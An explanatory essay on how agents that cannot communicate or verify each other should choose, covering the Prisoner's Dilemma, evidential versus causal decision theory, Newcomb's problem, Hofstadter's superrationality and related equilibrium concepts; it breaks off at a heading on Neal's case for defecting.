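# Decision rules for agents that cannot verify what other agents will do

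## Choosing without seeing what others choose

Game theory studies choices whose results also depend on what other agents choose. The agents may be people, firms, states or computer programs. Usually they can learn or influence what the others will do, because they talk beforehand, expect to meet again, or sign an agreement that a court will enforce. A smaller body of work, split between game theory and philosophy, concerns agents that cannot send messages, meet again, hold anyone to a promise or look inside another agent to see how it decides. Each must choose before learning what the others chose, though they need not choose at the same moment. Two firms writing sealed bids are close to this position, and so are two copies of a program running on separate machines.

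An agent that cannot see what others choose can rely only on its beliefs about them. Most of the disagreement is over whether the agent should choose differently if it believes the others think in much the same way as it does.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, usually credited to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation. In early 1950 they had two colleagues play the game a hundred times in a row, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), and the mathematician Albert Tucker later supplied the story. A prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers both the same deal. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, they get token sentences. Staying silent is called "cooperating"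 (with the other suspect), and confessing is called "defecting".

Replace the sentences with numbers, where more is better, and call the players Anna and Ben. Anna's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| Anna cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Anna defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same payoffs to test how language models play. The payoffs represent everything a player cares about, including any fondness Anna has for Ben, so the dilemma can arise even between unselfish players, such as two charities with different causes.

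If Ben cooperates, Anna gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If he defects, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is better for her by 1 in both cases, which makes it a dominant action, one that beats every alternative whatever the other players do. She can work this out from her own payoffs without predicting what Ben will do. Ben is in the same position, so both defect and get 1 each, although each would have got 2 if both had cooperated.

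Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone. If both players cooperate, either gains by switching to defection (3 instead of 2). If only one cooperates, that player gains by defecting too (1 instead of 0). If both defect, a player who switches alone gets 0 instead of 1.

Each of these payoffs is the sum of two separate amounts: a player gets 2 if the other cooperates, and 1 if she herself defects. Tewolde and colleagues put it in terms of cooperating, which lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. Not every Prisoner's Dilemma splits this way. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, for instance, defecting gains 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector. In Anna and Ben's game, she controls the 1 in her payoff and he controls the 2. Any argument that she should cooperate for her own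 sake, without being able to check on him, has to connect her choice to the 2 he controls.

The same conflict arises in larger groups. In the three-player public goods game that Tewolde and colleagues use, each player has one unit and can keep it or put it into a common pot. The pot grows by half and is then split equally among the three. A contributed unit returns only half a unit to its contributor, so each player does better by keeping it, whatever the others do. Yet each player ends with 1.5 units if everyone contributes, compared with 1 if everyone keeps their unit.

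### What talk, repetition, contracts and open code would change

Talk alone would change the least. Anna and Ben could promise each other to cooperate, but nothing would bind them to their promises, so defection would remain the dominant strategy for both.

In a repeated game, a player who defects can lose the other's cooperation in later rounds. Suppose both players follow grim trigger, the rule "cooperate until the other defects, then defect for ever". With the payoffs above, neither gains by defecting first if each round has at least an even chance of being followed by another. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, point out that some games happen only once, such as nuclear war.

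An enforceable contract changes the payoffs. If a lone defector had to pay the cooperator 1.5, their payoffs of 3 and 0 would become 1.5 each, and cooperation would be dominant.

Suppose Anna and Ben each submit a program to play for them, and each program can read the other's code. If both submit the same program, one that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, they are in equilibrium, because any change to one program makes the other defect. But two programs with the same intent and different wording would defect on each other. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaces the test for identical text with a search for a proof that the opponent will cooperate, and shows that two programs using this search do cooperate.

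In the last three cases, either the other player's action depends on something a player does or submits, or defecting has worse consequences. Without any of these changes, the dominance argument still holds, unless similarity between the players alone can have some of the same effect.

### Causal and evidential decision theory

The answer depends on how one computes an act's expected payoff, which is the average of its possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. The difficulty is deciding which probabilities to use.

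Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the act with the highest expected payoff conditional on choosing it. Anna therefore treats her own act as evidence about what Ben will do. Suppose she thinks Ben reasons much as she does, and so will cooperate with probability 0.9 if she cooperates and 0.1 if she defects. Her expected payoff is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 from cooperating and 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.2 from defecting, so under EDT she should cooperate. If Ben were an exact copy, certain to do the same as Anna, she would get 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. If he were a stranger and her choice were no evidence about his, the two probabilities would be equal and she should defect.

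Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best causal effects and ignores what the act merely indicates. Anna's act has no effect on Ben's, because he is in another room and won't learn of it before he chooses. She must therefore use the same probability *q* that he cooperates when she evaluates each of her options. Cooperating is worth 2*q* and defecting is worth 2*q* + 1. Defecting is better by 1 whatever *q* is, so CDT gives the same result as the dominance argument, however similar the players are.

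Evidential and causal decision theory agree in most decisions. Studying, for example, both raises a student's chance of passing and is evidence that the student will pass. The theories disagree when an act is evidence of something it does not cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives a medical case in which a condition and a pleasant habit have a common cause. The habit is evidence of the condition, but giving it up would not improve one's health. Evidential reasoning seems to count against the habit, while causal reasoning does not. Similarly, cooperating with a psychological twin is evidence that the twin will cooperate but does not cause the twin to do so, which the entry describes as "auspicious but not efficacious".

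### Newcomb's problem and Lewis's argument

Philosophers mostly debate this dispute using a different example, Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb invented and Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take an opaque box alone or take both it and a transparent box that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has already guessed the choice and put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it guessed that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time whichever choice the agent makes, the agent's expected payoff is $990,000 conditional on taking one box and $11,000 conditional on taking both, so EDT recommends taking only the opaque box. CDT recommends taking both, because the choice can't change what is already in the opaque box, and the two boxes together always hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone.

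*Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, by the philosopher David Lewis (1979), argues that the two puzzles are the same. It restates the Prisoner's Dilemma with Newcomb's money. Each prisoner may take or decline $1,000, and each receives $1,000,000 if and only if the other declines the $1,000. Nothing a prisoner does now can affect whether he receives the million. The same is true in Newcomb's problem, and the only difference is that the million there depends on a prediction instead of the other prisoner's choice.

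Lewis then removed that difference in stages. The prediction need not come before the choice, since the puzzle requires only that the choice has no effect on it. No one even needs to make a prediction, as long as some process takes place from which the choice could have been predicted, and the million depends on the outcome of that process. The best such process is simulation: building a replica of the agent, putting it in the same predicament and watching what it does. The most readily available replica is another person in the same predicament, such as the other prisoner.

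Lewis argued that a fellow prisoner, though a poor replica of the agent, is good enough to make the Prisoner's Dilemma a Newcomb problem. With a million and a thousand at stake, and value proportional to money, EDT and CDT disagree once the agent's estimate of the chance that the two will decide alike, averaged over the agent's two options, exceeds 0.5005. This threshold rises as the thousand grows relative to the million, and is much higher for payoffs of 2 and 1. Some philosophers deny that the two puzzles are the same; the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on the Prisoner's Dilemma cites Hurley and Bermúdez for arguments that they differ significantly.

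If Lewis is right, someone who takes one box for evidential reasons should also cooperate with a near-copy, and someone who takes both should defect. The argument does not show which pair of answers is correct. Lewis took both boxes and defected, "no matter how much alike the two partners may be". On this view, Anna can use their similarity to predict what Ben will probably do, but not to control it. She is better off by 1 if she defects, whatever he is doing.

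The obvious objection to taking both boxes is that people who take only one end up rich. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, describes one-boxers as persuaded by conditionals such as "if I take one box I will be a millionaire", and those conditionals are true. Similarly, agents who cooperate with their exact copies get 2, while agents who defect against theirs get 1. Defenders of CDT accept this but reply that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality, and that a one-boxer, however rich, would have had $1,000 more by taking both boxes. Some one-boxers answer that with a perfect predictor the choice is simply between a million and a thousand. The philosopher Howard Sobel held that even certainty about the prediction makes no difference, because dominance still applies.

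More facts about Ben would probably not settle the disagreement. Both sides can accept every probability in the example, including how often copies match, and still disagree about which ones should guide a choice.

Lewis thought that Prisoner's Dilemmas were "deplorably common in real life" and that the partners in them are often alike enough for one's choice to be evidence of the other's. Conitzer and Oesterheld add that software is routinely copied, so a program acting for one person may well meet a copy or near-copy acting for another. Experimenters have found that real twins cooperate with each other more often than strangers do, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nothing suggests that they do so because of evidential reasoning.

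### Acts and policies

Many defenders of CDT concede that an agent who expects to face Newcomb's problem has good causal reasons to become, beforehand, the sort of agent who takes one box, since the predictor will respond to that disposition. They still hold that taking one box is irrational, even for an agent who rationally prepared to do so.

A decision rule can evaluate acts or policies. An act is what an agent does on one occasion, while a policy specifies what it would do for each thing it might observe. Suppose Ben now moves second and sees what Anna did. He has two acts but four policies: always cooperate, always defect, copy Anna, or do the opposite. If Anna knew he would copy her, she would cooperate (2 instead of 1), and he would get 2 as well. But once she has cooperated, his best act is to defect and take 3. If she foresees this, she defects and he gets 1. David Hume described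 the same problem with two farmers whose corn ripens on successive days. Neither helps the other, and both lose their harvests. Ben does better with the policy of copying than with the policy of defecting, provided Anna can rely on him to follow it. This difference between the best act and the best policy motivates updateless rules, which pick a policy before any observation and then stick to it.

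Policies matter even when no agent sees another's move, because agents often know different things. Private information is what one agent knows and others do not, such as an observation, its own goals or its own reliability. For example, Anna has heard that the north station is closed, and Ben has not. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) studies an extreme case, in which agents are so far apart in the universe that they can never communicate. Each player in the model has a "type", which stands for its values and circumstances. A player knows its own type but has only probabilities for everyone else's. Two perfect copies with different information may follow the same policy and still act differently.

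How much a player can infer about someone else's choice from her own also depends on the game. In a symmetric game, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, every player faces the same options and payoffs, so swapping the players' positions would change nothing. A game between an investor and a borrower is not symmetric, so "the other will do what I do" has no clear meaning in it. In a common-interest game, all players get equal payoffs in every outcome. For example, two friends who have lost touch each pick a station, and both win only if they pick the same one. Neither is tempted to cheat, but they may still pick different stations.

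Any rule for choosing without verification must therefore specify what links one agent's choice to the others' and what happens if that link is weaker than the agent thinks. Douglas Hofstadter's superrationality assumes that equally rational players of a symmetric game reach the same answer, while an evidential reasoner may rely only on a statistical resemblance. Anna cooperated because her estimates of 0.9 and 0.1 gave her an expected payoff of 1.8. If Ben actually cooperates half the time whatever she does, her expected payoff from cooperating is 1, compared with 2 from defecting.

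## Superrationality in symmetric games

Anna's evidential case for cooperating with Ben rested on two estimates, 0.9 and 0.1, of what he would do. In *Metamagical Themas*, which reprints his 1983 *Scientific American* columns, Hofstadter (1985) argued that players of a symmetric game can do without such estimates if all of them are rational. If reasoning alone determines what to do, it must give the same answer to everyone in the same position, just as long division does. Each player can therefore count on the others to reach the same answer she does, whatever it is. Hofstadter called players superrational if they reason this way and rely on each other to do so.

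He published no full theory, according to LessWrong, an online forum whose members discuss decision theory, but his treatment of the Prisoner's Dilemma amounts to a procedure:

1. Check that the game is symmetric.
2. Assume that reasoning leads to exactly one answer, which every player will then give.
3. Ignore all outcomes in which players give different answers.
4. Among the outcomes that remain, choose the one that pays best. Because the game is symmetric, the players can't disagree about which one that is.

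In Anna and Ben's game, step 3 leaves mutual cooperation, at 2 each, and mutual defection, at 1 each. Both therefore cooperate.

The argument predates its name, and Barasz and colleagues trace it to Anatol Rapoport in the 1960s. They quote a later version that compares the two players to good students working out the same sum. The philosopher Lawrence Davis defended a similar "argument from symmetry" in 1977 and 1985. According to *Common Knowledge and Davis's Argument from Symmetry in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995), he meant it to show that cooperating in a single game is rational under certain conditions.

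### Hofstadter's experiment

Hofstadter posed the prisoner's dilemma to twenty friends by letter. Each was to telephone him with a single choice, cooperate or defect, which would apply in his or her pairings with all nineteen others. In each pairing, two cooperators would get $3 each, two defectors would get $1 each, and a defector paired with a cooperator would get $5 while the cooperator got nothing. Each friend would collect $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected. He asked them to make as much money as they could, regardless of whether they beat the others, and not to consult anyone.

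He expected most of them to cooperate. Fourteen defected and six cooperated, so the defectors got $43 each and the cooperators $15. Any one of the six would have got $39 by defecting if everyone else had chosen the same way.

Sidney Nagel lost sleep over the problem and wanted to cooperate, but could find no justification, because he might as well treat the others' choices as already fixed. The cooperators whose reasons Hofstadter reported did not use Hofstadter's argument either. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would feel better about money he had earned by cooperating, Charles Brenner did not want a magazine to record him as a defector, and Chris Morgan flipped a coin.

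Scott Buresh came closest to Hofstadter's reasoning. He noticed that he was inclined to cooperate about a third of the time, assumed he was typical, and predicted six or seven cooperators, which was almost exactly right. He then calculated that defecting against such a group would pay about three times as much as cooperating, and defected. He used his inclinations, but not his final decision, as evidence about what the others would do.

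The result is weak evidence about the argument itself, because Hofstadter's letter described the players as about equally bright but did not say that they would all rely on reasoning alone and knew this of each other. He later wished that it had. The result does suggest that clever people seldom find the argument without help. This weakens the comparison with long division, where nearly all of them would have got the same answer.

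### When the common answer is to roll a die

Hofstadter also checked whether superrational players would do better by randomising. Suppose Anna and Ben each cooperate with probability *p*. With the payoffs in the worked example, each expects 1 + *p*, which is highest when *p* is 1. With Hofstadter's dollar payoffs, each expects 1 + 3*p* − *p*², and *p* = 1 is again best. But randomising can be better in other Prisoner's Dilemmas. If a lone defector got 5 instead of 3 in Anna and Ben's game, each would expect 1 + 3*p* − 2*p*². The best shared choice would then be to cooperate with probability 3/4, which would give each an expected payoff of 2.125, compared with 2 if both always cooperated.

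Solving Hofstadter's Platonia dilemma requires randomising. A trillionaire invites twenty people to send a telegram bearing their name. If exactly one telegram arrives, its sender wins a billion dollars. Otherwise, nobody wins anything. The players do not know who the others are and may not share the prize. Nobody wins if all twenty send a telegram or if none do, so neither choice works as a common answer.

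Suppose instead that everyone sends with probability *p*. A given player wins if she sends and the other nineteen do not, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*)¹⁹. *Superrational types* (Tohmé and Viglizzo, 2018) derives the best *p* for any number of players by setting the slope of this expression to zero. With twenty players, that gives 1 − *p* = 19*p*, so *p* is 1/20. The probability that somebody wins is 20 × 1/20 × 0.95¹⁹, or about 0.38. Each player's own chance is a twentieth of that, just under 2 percent.

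A player whose die comes up "don't send" seems to have nothing to lose by sending anyway, and she has a lot to gain. If the other nineteen obey their dice, she wins with probability 0.38 by sending whatever she rolls, compared with 0.019 by following the plan. Hofstadter replied that someone who would ignore an unwelcome roll never really decided to follow the die. For people who doubted their own willpower, he imagined a button that rolls the die and irrevocably acts on the result, though he thought superrational players would not need it. His rule therefore has to be applied to policies rather than individual actions, because under the best common policy most players must do something that looks pointless once they have rolled.

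He also ran a real lottery for his readers, with a prize of $1,000,000 divided by the total number of entries. Anyone could claim any number of entries on a single postcard. Hofstadter guessed that about 10,000 people would think the problem through, and calculated that each of them should enter once with probability 1/6,667, for an expected prize of nearly $520,000. More than 2,000 people wrote in. Of these, 1,133 asked for one entry, 33 for a million, and 14 for a googolplex, a 1 followed by a googol of zeros, so the prize was practically zero. Many who entered once thought of themselves as cooperators, but the 1,133 single entries alone would have cut the prize to less than $900. Hofstadter's calculation depends on the number of players, which he could only guess.

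### Superrational outcomes and Nash equilibria

In a payoff table with the same actions along both sides, the outcomes in which the players choose alike lie on the diagonal. Fourny (2017), in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, defines a Hofstadter equilibrium as the diagonal outcome with the highest payoff. In symbols, everyone plays an action *v* such that

*u*ᵢ(*v*, …, *v*) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*w*, …, *w*)

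for every player *i* and every alternative *w*, where *u*ᵢ is player *i*'s payoff. Tohmé and Viglizzo use the same inequality. They call an action that satisfies it "superrationally justifiable", and an outcome in which everyone plays the same such action a superrational profile. Every symmetric game with finitely many actions has at least one, because the players all get the same payoff at each point on the diagonal and one of those payoffs must be the highest. Tohmé and Viglizzo prove the same for randomised actions.

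Testing whether a profile is superrational means changing every player's action at once, whereas testing whether it is a Nash equilibrium means changing only one player's at a time. A profile can pass either test and fail the other, as two small games show.

| Game | Superrational profile | Nash equilibria without randomising |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Both cooperate: 2 each | Both defect: 1 each |
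| Each player gets 1 if they choose different actions, 0 if they choose the same | Both randomise evenly: 0.5 each on average | One takes each action: 1 each |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, superrational players do better than they would at the Nash equilibrium. In the second game, also analysed by Tohmé and Viglizzo, they get 0 without randomising and an average of 0.5 with it, while either Nash equilibrium would give both players 1. This comparison slightly overstates the advantage of Nash equilibrium, because two players in identical positions who cannot talk have no obvious way to settle who takes which action.

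The rule also gives no single answer when the best outcomes tie. For the two friends who each pick a station, "both go north" and "both go south" are equally good, and the rule gives no way to choose between them. Fourny excludes ties for this reason, and is unsure what Hofstadter would have thought of them.

### The fallacy of the twins

Applied to Anna, Hofstadter's argument has six steps:

1. She and Ben face the same options and payoffs, and both know it.
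2. Each relies on reasoning alone and can count on the other to do so.
3. Reasoning leads to exactly one answer.
4. So the two of them will give the same answer.
5. So she should compare only the outcomes in which they give the same answer.
6. She prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection, so she should cooperate.

A defender of the dominance argument can accept everything up to step 4, agreeing that reasoning leads to one answer and that both players will give it, but holding that the answer is to defect. The defender disputes step 5, where the game theorist Ken Binmore saw a mistake he called the "fallacy of the twins". Even if two rational players will choose alike, it does not follow that if one of them chose differently, the other would too. The rules of the game allow Anna to defect while Ben cooperates. If only matching outcomes were possible, she would be choosing for both of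 them, and the game would have only one player.

Bonanno, in *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, restates this objection as a condition on beliefs. Anna must consider the same actions by Ben possible whichever action she supposes she takes. Bonanno cites the philosophers William Harper and Robert Stalnaker, who hold that such independence is part of what it means for players to choose simultaneously. Anna violates the condition if she believes that Ben will cooperate if she does and defect if she does. But Bonanno also shows that her belief is logically coherent and makes cooperating her best choice. Critics therefore need a further principle to call her irrational, and the independence condition is itself what the two sides dispute.

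Hofstadter expected people to accuse him of believing in "voodoo", and answered with a story about arithmetic. A schoolgirl calculates that 507 divided by 13 is 49, then notices her mistake and writes 39. She changes her mind about what the other pupils' sealed envelopes contain, but does not imagine that she has changed their answers. The story shows that his argument needs no strange kind of causation, but it does not establish step 5. The schoolgirl writes 39 because it is correct, and would do so even if she would be better off with everyone writing 49. A superrational player, unlike someone doing long division, is supposed to discover which answer is correct by comparing how well she would do if each of them were.

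He also replies to players who hope to exploit the others. You might want a friend with exactly your taste in music to go to the concert you are missing and tell you about it, but her taste will lead her to the concert you chose. Similarly, if Anna expects Ben to cooperate because he thinks as she does, she loses her reason to expect it once she decides to defect. This is a good argument against hoping for the payoff of 3, but it does not refute the dominance argument, because defecting also earns Anna 1 more than cooperating if Ben defects.

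Fourny offers probably the strongest defence by disputing what would have happened if Anna had chosen differently. She was free to defect, but if she had, it would have been because reasoning led to defection, and then Ben would have defected too. Fourny follows the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy in separating this kind of dependence from causation. For instance, measurements on two entangled particles can depend on each other although neither causes the other. On this account, causal decision theory adds the assumption that if a choice had been different, everything it could not have caused would have stayed the same.

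Neither side can easily prove the other wrong about this. As Bonanno points out, imagining that someone chose differently usually requires changing something else about the situation. If a player in a coordination game had made the other choice, either she would have had the same beliefs about her partner and been irrational, or she would have been rational and had different beliefs. Logic alone does not determine whether to hold her beliefs or her rationality fixed.

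Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass use a weaker assumption, which they call common counterfactual belief of rationality. Under this assumption, all players are rational, each believes that the others would still be rational if she switched her choice, each believes that the others believe this, and so on. It leaves open what the others would do in response to a switch, so a player can rule out an action only if its highest possible payoff is lower than the lowest possible payoff of some other action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this rules out neither action, since cooperating can yield 2 and defecting can yield as little as 1.

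Fourny (2017), in *Common Counterfactual Belief of Rationality Subsumes Superrationality on Symmetric Games*, proves that the superrational action always survives this test, however many times the players repeat it. Its highest possible payoff is at least its payoff on the diagonal. That diagonal payoff is at least as high as any other action's diagonal payoff, which is at least as high as that other action's lowest possible payoff. The superrational outcome also gives each player at least as much as she could guarantee herself. Mutual defection passes both tests too, so the weaker assumption permits superrational cooperation without requiring it.

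Binmore also argued, in a passage Barasz and colleagues quote, that a theory of rational play should cover opponents who reason differently and "should include the capacity to exploit bad play by the opponents". Hofstadter's definition covers only groups in which everyone is superrational and counts on everyone else to be. He gave players no way to tell whether they belong to such a group, and most of his friends did not belong to one.

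His friend Bob Wolf, a mathematician who argued for defecting, invented a game that isolates this problem. Twenty people sit in separate cubicles, and each can push a button for a guaranteed $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. Superrational players hold back. This is also a Nash equilibrium, since no one gains by pushing if the others hold back. Wolf said he would push anyway. Holding back pays more on average only if the chance that all nineteen others hold back is above 10 percent. If they decide independently, each must have about an 89 percent chance of holding back.

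Hofstadter saw that superrational reasoning can make this worse. A player who notices that she is hesitating, and assumes she is typical, will conclude that everyone is hesitating, which gives her a stronger reason to push. He called this "reverberant doubt" and thought it would spread fastest among the cleverest players. Treating one's own thinking as typical can therefore destroy trust as easily as create it. When the players are only roughly alike, the payoffs determine how much doubt they can have and still cooperate.

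### When the players' positions differ

Suppose Anna and Ben each choose between a boxing match and a ballet. If both go to the boxing, she gets 2 and he gets 1. If both go to the ballet, she gets 1 and he gets 2. If they go to different events, both get nothing. Tohmé and Viglizzo show that this game, called the Battle of the Sexes, has no superrational profile. The players agree that they should go to the same event, but they disagree about which one.

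Randomising does not help. If both choose boxing with probability *p*, Anna's expected payoff is 3*p*² − 2*p* + 1, which is highest when *p* is 1, while Ben's is 3*p*² − 4*p* + 2, which is highest when *p* is 0. (Tohmé and Viglizzo give the best values as 1/3 and 2/3, which are actually the worst, but their conclusion stands.)

The rule does give an answer if the players call their options "my favourite" and "the other's favourite", because the game is then symmetric. Each player should pick at random with even odds, for an average payoff of 0.75. That is less than the 1 that even the less happy player gets when they meet. The rule's answer also depends on what the players call their options, which is uncomfortable.

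In many games no relabelling makes the positions equivalent. Fourny extends superrationality to these by dropping the appeal to symmetry and assuming perfect prediction instead. He makes two assumptions about the players. Under "necessary rationality", they are rational and would still have been rational if any of them had acted differently. Under "necessary knowledge of strategies", they correctly foresee the outcome and would also have foreseen any other outcome. He then eliminates, round by round, the outcomes that cannot occur between such players. In this example Anna chooses the row and Ben the column:

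| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 6, 8 | 1, 2 | 4, 4 |
| Middle | 3, 1 | 0, 7 | 2, 3 |
| Bottom | 7, 0 | 8, 5 | 5, 6 |

In round one, Anna can guarantee herself 5 by playing Bottom, and Ben can guarantee himself 3 by playing Right. Neither would knowingly accept less, so every outcome that gives Anna less than 5 or Ben less than 3 is impossible. Only Top–Left (6, 8), Bottom–Centre (8, 5) and Bottom–Right (5, 6) remain.

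In round two, the players work out their guarantees again, counting only the outcomes that remain. Top guarantees Anna 6, because it can now lead only to Top–Left, while Bottom still guarantees her only 5. Left guarantees Ben 8. Both outcomes in the bottom row give Ben less than 8, so they are impossible too. This leaves Top–Left as the solution, with 6 for Anna and 8 for Ben.

Both players do better under perfect prediction than in the game's only Nash equilibrium, Bottom–Right, which pays Anna 5 and Ben 6. But Anna has to play Top even though Bottom is her dominant action and would pay her 7 instead of 6 against Left. She doesn't switch because Ben would have foreseen it and would not have played Left, which would then have paid him nothing.

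The same method solves the Prisoner's Dilemma without using symmetry. Defecting guarantees 1, which eliminates the two outcomes in which one player gets 0. Cooperating then guarantees 2, which eliminates mutual defection.

Fourny calls the surviving outcome a Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium. A game has at most one, and no other outcome is better for both players. Some games have none. Of the 12 million three-by-three games he tried, about 9 million had one. Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight, does not. If both swerve, they get 2 each. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3. If neither does, they get 0. The first round eliminates the crash. Going straight then appears to guarantee 3, but no outcome gives both drivers that much, so no outcome survives. Under Hofstadter's rule, both drivers should swerve, so Fourny's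 method does not cover every game that the original rule does.

It also requires that players never randomise and are never indifferent between two outcomes, which excludes the Platonia dilemma on both counts. Fourny conjectures that players cannot satisfy both assumptions made about them and also be logically omniscient in every possible situation.

He argues that players who believe they are rational and predict each other correctly will, in practice, reach the same outcome whether or not the belief is true. But both players have to believe it, and neither can check that the other does. If Anna plays Top because of this belief while Ben expects her to play her dominant action and so plays Right, they get 4 each. At the Nash equilibrium, she would have got 5 and he would have got 6.

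## How strong the link between choices must be

Real partners are rarely exact copies, so an evidential reasoner has to know how much resemblance is enough. Let *a* be the probability that Ben cooperates if Anna does, and *b* the probability that he cooperates if she defects. Anna's expected payoff is 2*a* from cooperating and 1 + 2*b* from defecting. Under EDT she should therefore cooperate exactly when

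*a* − *b* > 1/2.

The difference *a* − *b* is the evidential link between the two players' choices. It is 1 for exact copies, 0 for strangers, and 0.8 with the estimates of 0.9 and 0.1 used earlier. The threshold is 1/2 because cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. Hamilton's rule in evolutionary biology has the same form, with genetic relatedness in place of the evidential link.

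Anna can expect Ben to cooperate and still do better by defecting. If *a* is 0.95 and *b* is 0.6, he will probably cooperate either way, but the link is only 0.35, and Anna expects 1.9 from cooperating and 2.2 from defecting. If *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.05, Ben is much less likely to cooperate, but the link is 0.55, and Anna should cooperate because she expects 1.2 from cooperating and 1.1 from defecting.

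### The matching threshold

It may be easier to estimate how likely Ben is to make the same choice as Anna. Suppose he matches her with probability *p*, whichever way she chooses. Then *a* is *p* and *b* is 1 − *p*, so the link is 2*p* − 1. It exceeds 1/2 only if *p* exceeds 3/4. Anna should therefore still defect against a partner who matches her 70 percent of the time, even though that is well above chance.

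For other payoffs, game theorists use four letters. *T*, the temptation, is the payoff for defecting on a cooperator, and *R*, the reward, is the payoff for mutual cooperation. *P*, the punishment, is the payoff for mutual defection, and *S*, the sucker's payoff, goes to a lone cooperator. Cooperating is worth *pR* + (1 − *p*)*S* and defecting is worth *pP* + (1 − *p*)*T*, so cooperating is better when

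*p* > (*T* − *S*) / ((*T* − *S*) + (*R* − *P*)).

By cooperating, Anna gains *R* − *P* if Ben will match her choice and loses *T* − *S* if he will do the opposite. In every Prisoner's Dilemma, *T* − *S* is larger than *R* − *P*, so the threshold always lies between 1/2 and 1.

| Payoffs | *T*, *R*, *P*, *S* | Ben must match with probability above |
|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 0.75 |
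| Hofstadter's letter | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 0.714 |
| Lewis's version of Newcomb's money | 1,001,000, 1,000,000, 1,000, 0 | 0.5005 |

To use the formula, Anna needs to know how often partners match cooperators and how often they match defectors. In the worked example, the average of those two rates must exceed 3/4. The share of past games in which two players chose alike is easily mistaken for *p*. Suppose 95 percent of people defect, each independently of the others. Two players will then match about 90 percent of the time, nearly always by both defecting. But Anna's partner has a 5 percent chance of cooperating whether or not she does, so their choices are not linked.

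### Fischer's theory of similarity

The psychologist Ilan Fischer built a theory of human behaviour on this formula and called it subjective expected relative similarity. In this theory, people form an impression of how likely the other player is to choose as they do, and cooperate if that likelihood exceeds a threshold set by the payoffs. The theory also covers other games. In 57 of the 78 basic types of game with two players and two options, a change in perceived similarity can change at least one player's best choice.

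One experiment tested the theory on 504 students, who played in pairs. Each pair first sat side by side and guessed whether each of twelve sequences of symbols came from a basketball player's shots or from coin tosses. They could see each other's last six guesses. The experimenters then put them in separate cubicles, where each made one choice in a single game. Before learning the result, each student rated how similar the other's thinking was to their own.

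Among students who played a Prisoner's Dilemma with a threshold of 0.61, 73.6 percent cooperated, compared with 43.5 percent of those who played with a threshold of 0.83. Students who gave a similarity rating in the upper half of the scale also cooperated more often than the rest (64.5 percent compared with 46.8 percent).

Both results fit the theory, but neither is strong evidence for it. *T* and *S* were 20 and 1 in both games, so the thresholds differed only because *R* − *P* was about 12 in one game and about 4 in the other. Players therefore gained about three times as much from mutual cooperation over mutual defection in the first game, which would also encourage players who were merely kind or trusting to cooperate. Since the students rated similarity after they had chosen, some cooperators may have decided only afterwards that their partners were like them. It would be better to tell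 players how similar they are before they choose, as in some later experiments.

### The tickle objection

A causal decision theorist can accept the whole calculation and deny that it has any bearing on what Anna should do, because CDT replaces *a* and *b* with a single probability, which removes the link between the choices. On this view, the threshold marks when cooperating would be evidence of a better outcome, not when it would cause one.

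Someone who accepts EDT can raise another objection. Suppose Anna and Ben are alike because they share a temperament. Half of all such pairs are warm and half are cold. Warm people cooperate 95 percent of the time and cold people 5 percent. If Anna knows nothing about her own temperament, *a* is 0.905 and *b* is 0.095, so the link is 0.81 and she should cooperate. But people can usually tell what they feel like doing. Once Anna notices that she is warm, she knows that Ben is warm too and will cooperate with probability 0.95, whatever she does. The link is then zero, so she should defect.

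Philosophers call this the "tickle" defence of EDT, because the agent feels a tickle of inclination before acting, and the tickle already provides all the information that the act would have given. The defence was meant for medical cases like the one in which a pleasant habit is a sign of a disease. In those cases, it keeps EDT from advising people to give up a harmless habit. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it removes the evidential case for cooperating. Hofstadter's friend Scott Buresh reasoned this way before he defected.

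Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, quotes a reply by the philosopher Arif Ahmed. Ahmed grants that the objection works if the common cause acts through an inclination that Anna can already observe. But she and Ben may instead share a way of deliberating whose result is partly a matter of chance. She can then know all her beliefs and desires, and which way she is leaning halfway through, but she can only find out where her reasoning will end by deciding. Until then, each option remains evidence about where Ben's similar reasoning will end.

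The reply shows that some link can survive self-knowledge, but it doesn't show that a strong one will. With Lewis's payoffs, a very weak link is enough, because it only has to exceed 0.001. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the link must still be more than half its greatest possible strength after Anna has taken account of everything she knows about herself. A link that strong is plausible for two copies of a program working through the same problem, but much less plausible for two people who merely have similar characters.

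### Neal's case for defecting

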